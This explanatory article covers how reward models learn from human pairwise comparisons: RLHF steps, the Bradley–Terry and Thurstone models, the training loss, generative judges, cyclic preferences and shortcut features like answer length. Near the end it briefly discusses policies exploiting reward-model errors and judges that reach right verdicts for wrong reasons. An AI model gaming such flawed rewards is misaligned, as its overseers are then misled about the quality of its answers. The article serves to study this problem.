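# How reward models learn to judge answers and explanations from human comparisons

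## What is a reward model, and why is it taught by comparisons?

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how people would judge a piece of writing. It takes a question and an answer and produces a number, and a higher number means people would probably prefer the answer. AI companies use reward models to train the language models that write chatbots' answers. This training requires judging far more answers than a company could pay people to read, so people judge a sample, and the reward model learns from their judgments and scores the rest.

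In most of the human judgements, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Each judgement provides very little information, and much of the research on reward models studies what a network can learn from it.

### Two explanations of the seasons

Suppose a student asks a chatbot why the seasons change, and the chatbot writes two explanations. In the first, which is short, it explains that Earth's axis is tilted and points the same way all year, so the northern half leans toward the Sun and gets more direct sunlight in June, and the southern half does in December. In the second, which takes three friendly paragraphs, it starts with the oval shape of Earth's orbit, compares the Sun to a campfire, and concludes that summer comes when Earth is closest to the Sun.

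The short explanation is right. NOAA's *Why does Earth have Seasons?*, a page for schools from the US ocean and weather agency, gives the tilt as 23.45 degrees and lists Earth as closest to the Sun in January (91.4 million miles, against 94.5 million at its farthest in July). If distance caused the seasons, as in the campfire explanation, the northern summer would fall around January. This mistake is very common. *A Private Universe*, a documentary film (Schneps and Sadler, 1988), asked graduating Harvard seniors what causes the seasons, and they confidently gave the distance explanation. One of them had taken several physics classes, so even an educated judge could easily pick the wrong explanation.

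In this example, the pupil's question is the prompt, and each explanation is an answer. The person who judges is an annotator, usually a paid contractor. A comparison is one judgement that one of two answers to the same prompt is better, and a preference dataset is a large collection of prompts, pairs of answers and choices. The language model that writes the answers is called the policy. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries things and receives a numerical reward for how they turn out. The program's policy is the rule it follows to choose what to do.

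In its simplest form, the dataset records which response an annotator chose but not why. If an annotator picks the campfire explanation, the dataset gains one more pair with that explanation marked as preferred, and the entry looks the same whether or not the annotator chose carefully.

### The steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reward models became well known through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI first had contractors write example answers and trained GPT-3, its language model at the time, to imitate them, then carried out three further steps.

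1. **Collect choices.** The policy writes several answers to a prompt and an annotator ranks them. About 40 contractors did this work, with four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, so this is a cheap way to get a lot of them. The dataset covered some 33,000 prompts.
2. **Fit the reward model.** The developers take a copy of the language model, remove the last layer, which predicts the next fragment of text, and put in a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network until the answers that annotators preferred tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. (The formula that links scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model.)
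3. **Train the policy against the reward model.** The policy answers fresh prompts, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human judgements attached. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The third step penalizes the policy for moving too far from its starting point, because the reward model's scores may mean little for text very different from the text it learned from. Developers can also repeat the process by sending the improved policy's answers to the annotators and fitting a new reward model.

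The procedure worked well. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But Ouyang and colleagues noted that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to "human values" at large.

Besides training a policy, a reward model can score several of the policy's answers to the same prompt so that only the highest-scoring one is kept. This method is called best-of-N, and it leaves the policy unchanged. A reward model can also evaluate whole models. Ouyang and colleagues used theirs to decide which version of their imitation-trained model to keep. They also used it to choose opening text that would get plain GPT-3 to follow instructions. Two of the authors each spent an hour looking for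 such text, and the team used the text with the highest reward model score. A reward model that scores campfires too highly would lead to bad choices in all of these uses.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), still treats this pipeline as the standard one, but there are now alternatives. Direct preference optimization trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For mathematics and programming, developers can often have a program check the answer instead of using human preferences. In the 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, the researcher Nathan Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer to check, for example when the question is which explanation is clearer.

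### Why people compare and do not grade

Annotators compare answers instead of marking them out of ten because a comparison doesn't require them to agree on what each mark means. Marks are also inconsistent. An annotator may give a decent explanation a seven in the morning, then give an equally decent one a five after reading several excellent ones. Another annotator may never give more than an eight.

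Psychologists worked out long ago how to get a scale from comparisons alone. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published in 1927, considered judges who look at two specimens of handwriting and say which is better. The same judge will give different verdicts on the same pair on different occasions, and Thurstone turned this inconsistency into the measuring instrument. Suppose that the excellence a judge perceives in a specimen varies from one occasion to the next, in a bell curve around some typical value. Two specimens of nearly equal quality will then each win about half the time, while a far better specimen will win almost always. So the share of wins measures the distance between them. In Thurstone's simplest case, where every specimen's bell curve has the same width and the two perceptions do not affect each other, the law reads:

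S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 × x₁₂

S₁ and S₂ are the specimens' positions on the scale, in units of the curve's standard deviation (its width), and x₁₂ is the first specimen's share of wins converted into standard deviations. If the first specimen wins 76 percent of the time, x₁₂ is about 0.71 and the specimens lie one unit apart. If it wins half the time, they lie at the same point. These distances come from comparisons alone, without anyone scoring either specimen.

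Thurstone also saw why a comparison might be more consistent than a mark. A judge in a generous mood sees more excellence than usual in both specimens, and to the extent that the mood raises both, it doesn't affect the comparison. He noted an opposite effect too, in which a fine specimen makes the one beside it look worse, but he thought this effect was slight for things as complex as handwriting. It might not be slight for explanations, since a curt paragraph about axial tilt could look worse beside three warm ones than it would alone.

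In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone recalled a test he had set himself. He would ask students which of two offences was more serious, tabulate the proportions, erase some of them, and see whether a theory could restore the missing entries. A reward model has to pass a harder version of this test, because it must score explanations that no annotator has ever seen. It can do so because it takes the text as input, whereas Thurstone's scale includes only items that judges have already compared with something.

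The evidence that people compare better than they grade is less solid than one might expect. Some exam researchers want to replace marking with comparison, but Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, objected that the method had spread to high-stakes tests with relatively little research behind it. Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, replied with findings from a decade of studies. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, an article from Cambridge Assessment, attributes the method's success to having many judges see each script, whereas usually only one examiner marks it. If that is right, much of the benefit comes from pooling opinions, and pooled marks might do about as well.

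The most direct evidence on reward models comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The paper reports that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, but this was an incidental observation, without figures. In an experiment with simulated judges instead of people, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores on simulated robots, where the size of the rewards varied a great deal. Neither method was consistently better on Atari games.

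A separate argument, and to my mind-free reading of the evidence the sturdier one, concerns what people can judge but cannot produce.

It is hard to steer a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip, or to write a formula that rewards one, but anyone can say which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. Christiano and colleagues trained the robot to do backflips using 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Similarly, many people who could not write a good explanation of the seasons can recognise one if they know the facts.

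### From backflips to chatbots

In the 2017 work, annotators watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and took a few seconds to make each choice. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues then turned to text in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), collecting 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. In 61 percent of cases, people preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those the posters had written. For a model ten times the size, trained only to imitate human summaries, people did so in 43 percent of cases.

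Stiennon and colleagues put much of their effort into the annotators, because annotators in an earlier project had liked summaries that the researchers thought poor. The team trained the annotators, answered their questions in a chat room and kept checking for agreement. Annotators ended up agreeing with researchers on 77 percent of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73 percent. So even with short summaries, careful people disagree on about a quarter of the pairs. Two years later, InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to nearly anything a customer might type.

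### A good answer and a good explanation

A good answer is right and does what the prompt asked, while a good explanation makes its particular reader understand. The short account of the seasons is a good answer, but it may still be a poor explanation for a ten-year-old who does not know what an axis is or cannot see why slanting light should warm the ground less. The campfire account is easy to follow and feels like a success, but it teaches the pupil something false, so it fails as both an answer and an explanation.

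A single comparison combines these two things, and the instructions to annotators affect which one counts more. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when they collected training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness in their final evaluations. An annotator who noticed the error in the campfire account might choose differently under the two instructions.

Another difficulty is that the annotator is not the person learning from the explanation. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors had to guess what the writer of a prompt wanted. With explanations, annotators must also guess what the reader already knows and whether the reader will retain the explanation. Schneps and Sadler found that students who saw their ideas about the seasons fail a test often gave them up, but sometimes blended them with the new ones or returned to them entirely. An annotator choosing between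 two explanations does not see how the reader's ideas change afterward.

### Examples and rules

Comparisons convey a standard of quality through judged examples, without anyone stating it, so this is called learning from examples. The alternative is specification by rules, in which someone writes the standard down, commonly as a rubric, a list of criteria that often have weights. A rubric for explaining the seasons might give most of its points for naming the Earth's tilt and for not attributing the seasons to distance from the sun, and a few for using words that a ten-year-old knows. Teachers have long used rubrics, with mixed results. The education blogger Didau describes markers trying to match an essay to the description at each mark boundary, and thinks people are very bad at it.

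An LLM judge can assess the answers instead. It is a language model that works from a prompt, without special training for the task. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reprints a well-known judging prompt. The prompt lists qualities such as accuracy, depth and level of detail, with instructions not to be swayed by length or order and to give a short explanation before the verdict. A generative reward model also writes out its reasoning first, but it is trained to judge.

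In practice the two approaches mix. OpenAI's contractors chose between answers using pages of written guidance. An LLM judge whose prompt includes the word "depth" relies on its training for the word's meaning, and that training may well have included human comparisons.

A reward model that prefers one explanation of the seasons to another may have learned something about truth and clarity, or only about length and polish, which often go along with them. It is also unclear whether people's choices can teach it to recognise a good argument when they disagree about the answer. Its scores may not hold for people who supplied none of the choices, or for answers unlike any the annotators saw. It also remains open whether a good teacher with a day to spare should spend it choosing between explanations or writing down what makes one good.

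## How does training turn comparisons into a score?

A reward model begins as an ordinary language model. During pretraining, the network learns to predict how passages continue from a huge amount of text, and in doing so learns to convert text into long lists of numbers called hidden states. It revises these lists layer by layer, and the list at the end of an answer reflects both the prompt and the whole answer. To make a reward model, developers add a layer that multiplies each number in that list by a weight and sums the results to produce the score.

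If the list has 4,096 numbers, this added layer has only 4,096 weights, while the network below it has billions. The layer's weights start out random, so the first scores mean nothing. Training adjusts these weights, and usually the rest of the network, until the scores predict which answers people choose. This requires a formula that connects scores to choices.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual formula comes from Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. They gave each competitor a strength and set the chance that one beats another equal to its share of their combined strength, so a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. Strengths have to be positive, and a network's output can be any number, so reward models treat the score r as the logarithm of the strength. The formula then becomes:

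P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give each answer an even chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 percent. Thurstone's bell curves lead to almost the same relation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the formula deliberately minimal. Using it doesn't require believing that human values are a single number.

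Suppose that, partway through training, the reward model scores the short axial-tilt explanation of the seasons at 1.2 and the campfire explanation at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the tilt explanation is 0.69.

### The loss and the update

An annotator now chooses. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the choice, is the negative natural logarithm of the chance the model gave to the answer that won:

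loss = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if the annotator picked the tilt explanation, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, if they picked the campfire one. The logarithm turns the product of many separate choices' probabilities into a sum of losses, so the scores with the lowest total loss are the ones that make the whole set of choices most probable.

Training then changes each weight in the network, written together as θ, in the direction that reduces the loss. The gradient gives that direction:

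gradient of the loss = −(1 − P) × (gradient of r_preferred − gradient of r_rejected)

Each training step pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. The strength of the push is 1 − P, the probability the model had given to the annotator making the opposite choice. In the example, this is 0.31 if the annotator agreed with the model and 0.69 if not, so the update is more than twice as large when they disagree.

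| Preferred answer's lead | Chance the model gave it | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Near-ties sit in the middle of the table, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) isn't quite right to describe the push as largest when the two scores are similar. The largest pushes come from comparisons that the model has in the wrong order. As a result, careless choices produce the largest updates late in training, when the model already predicts most of the careful ones.

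The push also changes the scores of many other answers, because every answer passes through the same weights. Choosing the campfire explanation will slightly raise the scores of other texts that the network represents in a similar way. A reward model can score new answers only because of this effect, which also spreads mistakes from one answer to others.

Two practices keep the network from memorizing the choices. According to Lambert, developers usually train on each comparison only once. Developers can also group related comparisons. When annotators rank several answers to one prompt, as they did for InstructGPT, the resulting comparisons overlap heavily. When OpenAI scattered these comparisons through the dataset, the model overfit, meaning it learned those particular answers too closely and did worse on new ones. OpenAI therefore processed all of a prompt's comparisons together and averaged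 them.

### What the network knows before the first comparison

Most of what a reward model knows comes from pretraining, since tens of thousands of comparisons are too few to teach a network English or astronomy. Researchers can estimate how much comes from pretraining by freezing the network and fitting only a small layer on top, called a linear probe. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compared probes on ordinary pretrained models with probes on models that had already had preference training. Their accuracy differed by less than 3 percent in most cases, so the pretrained networks already contained nearly all the information the probes could use.

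The choice of dataset mattered much more. Probes predicted about 75 to 80 percent of the choices in one dataset, Nectar, but only 58 to 62 percent in HH-RLHF, an early collection from Anthropic. The paper notes that annotators agreed with each other on about 63 percent of HH-RLHF and concludes that the probe had nearly reached the limit. The limit may be higher, though. It is 63 percent if some pairs are obvious and annotators choose at random on the rest, but if every pair is equally hard, a perfect predictor could match about 75 percent of the individual choices at the same rate of agreement.

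Training the whole network still helps. *DiT-Reward* (2026) built reward models for pictures on top of an image generator. With the generator frozen, the models predicted between 57.5 and 78 percent of choices on four tests. Training the generator too added 5.3 to 9.5 points. The frozen model's lowest score, 57.5 percent, was only 7.5 points better than guessing, and the further training more than doubled that margin.

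In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model without human choices between answers. They took captions that people had written for pictures and changed one fact in each, such as turning a red fence blue. They then trained a small layer on a frozen model to score the original above the altered copy. They used labelled data only to decide which of the frozen model's layers to read, and the best one was never the last. Their largest version, with a few thousand trained weights, beat GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by 6.6 points on one test of judging and at least matched it on two others.

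They also trained two such layers on different halves of the altered captions. The two did about equally well on a standard benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at detecting captions that mention things absent from the picture. Both layers used the same network, so the difference came from the comparisons, which determined which of the network's many distinctions counted toward the score. A pretrained model's training data probably includes hundreds of accounts of the Earth's tilt. The choices it is later trained on determine whether that knowledge affects its scores for explanations of the seasons. Unfortunately, they also determine how much length and polish affect those scores.

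### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives the tilt explanation 101.2 and the campfire one 100.4. The gap is still 0.8, so the chance, the loss and the update stay the same. Comparisons therefore can't determine the zero point of the scale.

The zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. If annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, adding 5 to the score of every explanation of the seasons and subtracting 3 from the score of every explanation of French verbs would not change the loss. So a seasons answer that scores 1.2 can't be compared with a French answer that scores 0.9, and neither score alone means that the answer is good. One of NVIDIA's reward models gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on a standard test, and its training did not define what either end of that range means.

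A developer can use Bradley–Terry scores to pick the best of several answers to one prompt, but can't use them alone to discard every answer below some fixed standard, because the scores provide no such standard.

The size of the gap between two scores, however, is meaningful. Doubling both scores would raise the predicted chance from 0.69 to 0.83, which can be checked against people's choices. But the gap measures how reliably people choose one answer over the other, which can differ from how much better that answer is. If two copies of the tilt explanation differ only by a spelling mistake, nearly everyone who notices it will choose the clean copy, so the model should learn a wide gap for a trivial fault. A serious error that half the annotators overlook may produce a narrower gap.

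### Why one comparison per answer can be enough

Bradley and Terry's method suits competitors who meet many times. It works well for Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of anonymous chatbots. One analysis of its votes covered 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. But most answers in a preference dataset appear in only one comparison. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) asked why the method still works there.

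A reward model predicts an answer's score from the hidden state, much as sports analysts predict a new team's strength from its players and budget. Thousands of comparisons between different answers therefore all help to estimate one function from hidden states to scores. Estimating a separate strength for each of N answers would take on the order of N log N comparisons. For a thousand answers that is several thousand comparisons, and a preference dataset would supply 500. Separate strengths would also give no estimate for an answer that had never been compared.

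Sun and colleagues proved that this can work if a true score exists, the score varies smoothly with the network's representation of the text, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Under these assumptions, as comparisons accumulate, a neural network of suitable size predicts the probability of each choice more and more accurately, and the differences between its scores approach the true differences over most of the space.

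The guarantee is reassuring in principle, but the guaranteed rate is very slow. The main term in the bound shrinks like n^(−s/(s+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, s measures smoothness and d is the number of values in the representation. With d = 2,048 and s = 4, even a million comparisons would reduce this term by less than 3 percent. Reward models learn much faster than that, presumably because the function they need is far simpler than the theorem's worst case. The success of linear probes also suggests this.

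The proof also shows which comparisons measure a gap well. If one answer always wins, the choices show that its lead is large but give little information about its size, so pairs of similar quality are better for measuring distance. But pairs can be too similar. When Sun and colleagues built a dataset from mid-quality answers to each prompt, reward models trained on it often failed to improve the choice of answers at all. Comparing answers across different prompts fixed much of this, and would also give the prompts' scores a common zero point. However, their "annotators" were existing reward models, which can put any two texts on one scale, whereas a person might struggle to say whether an explanation of the seasons is better than one about French verbs.

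Sun and colleagues also argue that a developer may not need accurate gaps between scores. To pick the best of several answers, a reward model only has to put them in the right order, and stretching the scale doesn't matter if it preserves that order. So they tried a cruder method that ignores the pairing. They labelled every answer as a winner or a loser, trained an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart, and used its confidence as the score.

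Across more than 12,000 runs, in which each reward model picked the best of 500 answers, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models. Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than about 10 percent of the annotators' choices were wrong. Human data is probably noisier than that. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project, the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, which implies that between 16 and 27 percent of individual choices differ from the majority view. However, the annotators in the 12,000 runs were simulated, and their errors followed a simple formula. The argument that only the order of scores matters is also weaker when the policy trains on the scores, because a policy that maximizes its average score, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point, responds to the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

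### Ratings, strength of preference and written reasons

A bare choice between two answers leaves out much of what an annotator could report. The longest-used alternative is regression, in which annotators rate each answer separately and the reward model learns to predict the rating. Its scores have a fixed meaning (4 for perfectly helpful, 0 for not helpful), so answers can be judged against a fixed standard. Comparing the two methods fairly is difficult because they need different data. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA collected both kinds for the same prompts and answers. Annotators rated each answer on a five-point scale for several qualities, then said which was better, by how much (slightly better, better or much better), and why. After removing cases where annotators disagreed widely or their overall preference was nearly even, the team had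 7,118 comparisons.

There are two obvious ways to use the strength of a preference, which the team coded as m = 1, 2 or 3:

margin loss = −log σ(gap − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(gap)

Here σ is the Bradley–Terry curve and the gap is the preferred answer's lead. The margin version requires a wider lead for a stronger preference, while the scaled version counts a strong preference as if it had occurred several times. When an answer that an annotator called much better already leads by 4, the margin version still pushes to widen the lead with a strength of 0.27, compared with only 0.05 for the scaled version. Meta used a margin for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 because, Lambert reports, the benefit had shrunk with scale.

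NVIDIA trained each type of reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested each one on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. The benchmark score is roughly pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model picks the better answer.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
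| Bradley–Terry, choices only | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with the final change in weights extrapolated | 94.1 |
| Writing a justification, then a verdict | 88.1 |
| Writing only the verdict | 90.0 |

Chance alone could move such a score by about half a point, so the best regression model and the scaled Bradley–Terry model are effectively tied. Ratings and comparisons seem to contain different information, since combining them gave the best result. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases, and training on ratings alone would leave out those preferences.

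The bottom of the table shows that learning to write out annotators' explanations made the model worse, which is surprising because explanations should teach a model more than verdicts alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network is better at finding its own reasons for a choice than at learning them from people's writing. They also caution that they had only about 6,600 free-form examples. Another possible reason is that imitation training rewards a model for reproducing an annotator's wording, most of which has no bearing on which answer is better.

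### Reward models that write out their reasons

More recent generative reward models mostly learn by trial and error. The model reads the prompt and both answers, writes an assessment and ends with a verdict. It does this several times for each comparison, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human choice and 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm then makes the wording of successful attempts more likely and that of failed attempts less likely. The common version, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If five of eight attempts reach the right verdict, those five become more likely and the other three less likely. If all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that comparison.

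Under this scheme the human choice is still the only signal, and any reasoning that ends in the right verdict receives the full reward. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wanted short advertisements for a product named Tips, with a limit of 100. The human annotator preferred the answer that named the product and stayed under 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same answer, but it praised the emoji and a heading that said the text would stay under the limit, and never checked the length. It identified none of the annotator's four points, while the larger o3 identified three.

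A reward model that is right for bad reasons may be dangerous to train against. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured spurious correctness, the share of right verdicts whose stated reasons miss the real grounds for the choice. They compared two generative reward models with almost the same accuracy (74.7 and 74.1 percent) on HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset. The spurious share was 59 percent for one and 40 percent for the other. When they used each model to train a copy of the same policy, rewards rose steadily for both policies, but the one trained against the model with the higher spurious share collapsed on outside tests while the other kept improving. Accuracy alone clearly didn't predict this difference, but two reward models that also differed in other ways are too few to show that bad reasons caused the collapse.

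The natural remedy is to reward the reasons too. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, train a reward model to work through four stages:

1. It lists the differences between the two answers, with quotations, and marks each as material or immaterial. Length and decoration count as immaterial unless the prompt asked for them.
2. It turns the material differences into criteria for this particular pair.
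3. It assesses both answers on each criterion.
4. It weighs the results and gives a verdict.

A much larger language model first wrote about 50,000 demonstrations for it to imitate. When writing the criteria, the larger model was given the prompt and the list of differences but not the answers, which made it harder to favour an answer first and then invent criteria to justify the choice. Chen and colleagues discarded every demonstration whose verdict disagreed with the recorded preference or whose quotations did not appear in the answers. The differences and criteria in the remaining demonstrations became the reference reasons.

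Trial and error on another 5,000 comparisons followed, with this reward:

reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × (share of the reference reasons found)

For the seasons, the references might be that the tilt explanation gives the true cause, that the campfire explanation gives a false one, and that only the tilt explanation fits opposite seasons in the two hemispheres. An attempt scores 0.67 if it picks the tilt explanation and finds two of the three references, but it scores 0 if it picks the campfire explanation, even if it finds all three. Each stated reason can match only one reference, so a vague remark can't be credited more than once. Reasons beyond the number of references don't count. When Chen and colleagues removed that cap, the model listed 8.1 differences per pair, up from 3.3.

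| Version of the 8-billion-parameter model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% |
| Then rewarded for verdicts only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% |
| Then rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% |

Rewarding only the verdicts nearly doubled spurious correctness. It also lowered the score on RM-Bench, a test designed to detect judges that are swayed by style, while the score on RewardBench, an easier test, went up.

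Training directly rewarded agreement with the reference reasons, which makes the fall to 5.1 percent less impressive. Those reasons also came largely from a bigger language model explaining the verdicts, though people supplied or checked many of the verdicts themselves. The gain on RM-Bench is better evidence, because that test scores only verdicts. Models that produce only a score can still compete with those that write out reasons. ArmoRM, a scoring model of similar size, reached 90.4 on RewardBench in the same comparison, against RIGHTDIFF's 86.1, though it reached only 67.7 on RM-Bench. It also needs only one pass through the network for each answer, while a generative model may write hundreds of words per verdict.

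### Preferences that go in a circle

Giving each answer a single score puts all the answers in one order. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C. People's preferences sometimes form a cycle instead, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes to comparisons based on different qualities. For example, someone might prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is friendlier.

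Preferences can also form a circle when every annotator is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) explains this with the Condorcet paradox, an old result about voting. If one annotator ranks three explanations A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model fits these choices best by giving all three explanations the same score. It then predicts a 50% chance for each side of every comparison, although the annotators split two to one each time.

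Even choices that contain no circles may not fit any set of scores exactly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that scores can reproduce a set of choices perfectly only if the log odds (the score gaps implied by the win rates) sum to zero around every loop. Suppose A beats B 69 percent of the time and B beats C 69 percent of the time. Each win rate implies a gap of 0.8, so A should lead C by 1.6 and win 83 percent of the time. If people actually choose A over C only 70 percent of the time, no scores fit exactly, even if everyone agrees on the order. In practice, the fitted scores are a compromise among the three win rates.

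A general preference model avoids the assumption by judging pairs directly. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a version in which the network turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, and a formula combines two vectors into a preference that changes sign when the answers swap places. If the answers were hands on a clock, and each beat any hand less than half a turn ahead of it, then twelve would beat four, four would beat eight, and eight would beat twelve. The drawback is that an answer no longer has a score of its own, only a chance of beating a particular other answer.

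Allowing for circular preferences also weakens the statistical guarantees on the estimates. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) illustrates this with a toy example in which annotators judge every pair among K answers n times and the true preferences come from scores. An estimator that assumes scores can average over all K − 1 pairs that include a given answer. An estimator that allows for circular preferences must estimate each pair from its own n judgements, so the guaranteed limit on its worst error is larger by a factor that grows like the square root of K. With 100 answers and 100 judgements per pair, the formulas guarantee with 95 percent confidence that every estimated preference probability is within about 0.04 of the truth if the estimator assumes scores, and within 0.25 if it allows for circular preferences.

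Formenti and colleagues worry that a policy could exploit the larger errors. They offer the example only as a heuristic argument, and it favours scores. It assumes that no circles exist, replaces the Bradley–Terry curve with a straight line, and compares guaranteed limits, which may be far from the actual errors. It also treats all pairs as unrelated. A real general preference model computes its vectors with a pretrained network, so a judgement about one pair still affects its predictions for similar pairs. Its disadvantage is therefore probably smaller than the example suggests.

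## What do reward models pick up from the comparisons?

An annotator may pick the axial-tilt explanation of the seasons because it is true, because it is short, or because the word "axis" sounds scientific. Training raises the scores of answers with any of these features, whichever formula connects scores to choices. Several standards would lead to the same choices, so we can't tell from the choices which one the annotators used. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

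### When the better explanation is usually the longer one

Suppose a preference dataset contains 100 pairs of explanations, and annotators always pick the better one. In 90 of the pairs, the better explanation is also the longer one. A reward model that always scores the longer explanation higher will match 90 of the 100 choices. Only the other ten pairs provide evidence against this rule.

Those ten pairs affect training more than their number suggests. A Bradley–Terry model that uses only length fits the choices best when it scores the longer explanation 2.2 higher, giving it a 90 percent chance of being chosen. Each of the 90 ordinary pairs then pushes the weight on length up with a strength of 0.1, and each of the ten exceptions pushes it down with a strength of 0.9. The totals are 9 in each direction, so the weight stops changing. But all 100 pairs still push up the weight on any feature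 that tracks real quality, and half of that push comes from the ten exceptions. If the network can recognise quality and the choices are accurate, quality will gradually outweigh length.

Annotators make mistakes, and those mistakes may favour the longer explanation. Suppose the longer explanation is better in 90 of 100 comparisons, and annotators wrongly choose it in five of the other ten. The longer explanation then wins 95 comparisons, and so does the better one. A reward model that judges only length predicts the annotators' choices as accurately as one that judges only quality, and a model that can use both fits those choices best by giving them equal weight. Researchers call a feature like length a shortcut when it correlates with quality in the training data and the model learns it instead of quality.

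### Which features predict the choices

Researchers used to look for shortcuts by listing possible ones, such as length or politeness, and testing each. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that needs no list. The paper distinguishes measurable preferences, the ways a dataset's paired answers differ, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict which answer annotators chose. A preference between secular and traditional answers, for example, isn't measurable if the two answers in every pair share the same outlook.

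The method has three steps:

1. An existing model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one answer's list from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites such lists as combinations of a few recurring features. It learns 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair.
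2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in a short phrase, such as "uses emojis". Another language model applies the phrase to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the phrase only if the results correlate with the feature.
3. A regression estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held fixed.

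The third step uses this formula, where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve:

P(A beats B) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

The feature's value is positive if answer A has more of the feature than answer B, and negative if it has less. A positive β therefore means that annotators tended to choose the answer with more of the feature, after accounting for any preference for length.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets: Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF, Reddit comments with their upvotes, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 mixture, and two collections of conversations about values, PRISM and Community Alignment. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, so the results mostly concern taste and judgement.

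The readable features capture much of what a reward model can predict. The researchers measured prediction by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On the five datasets they examined most closely, fine-tuned reward models averaged 0.766 and the readable features averaged 0.672. On average, the features recovered 67 percent of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but the share was 93 percent for Chatbot Arena, 77 percent for PRISM and only 30 percent for HH-RLHF. Most of what a reward model learns from HH-RLHF is therefore still unexplained. On Chatbot Arena, a few simple patterns predict votes nearly as well as a reward model does, but this doesn't prove that the reward model relies on the same patterns.

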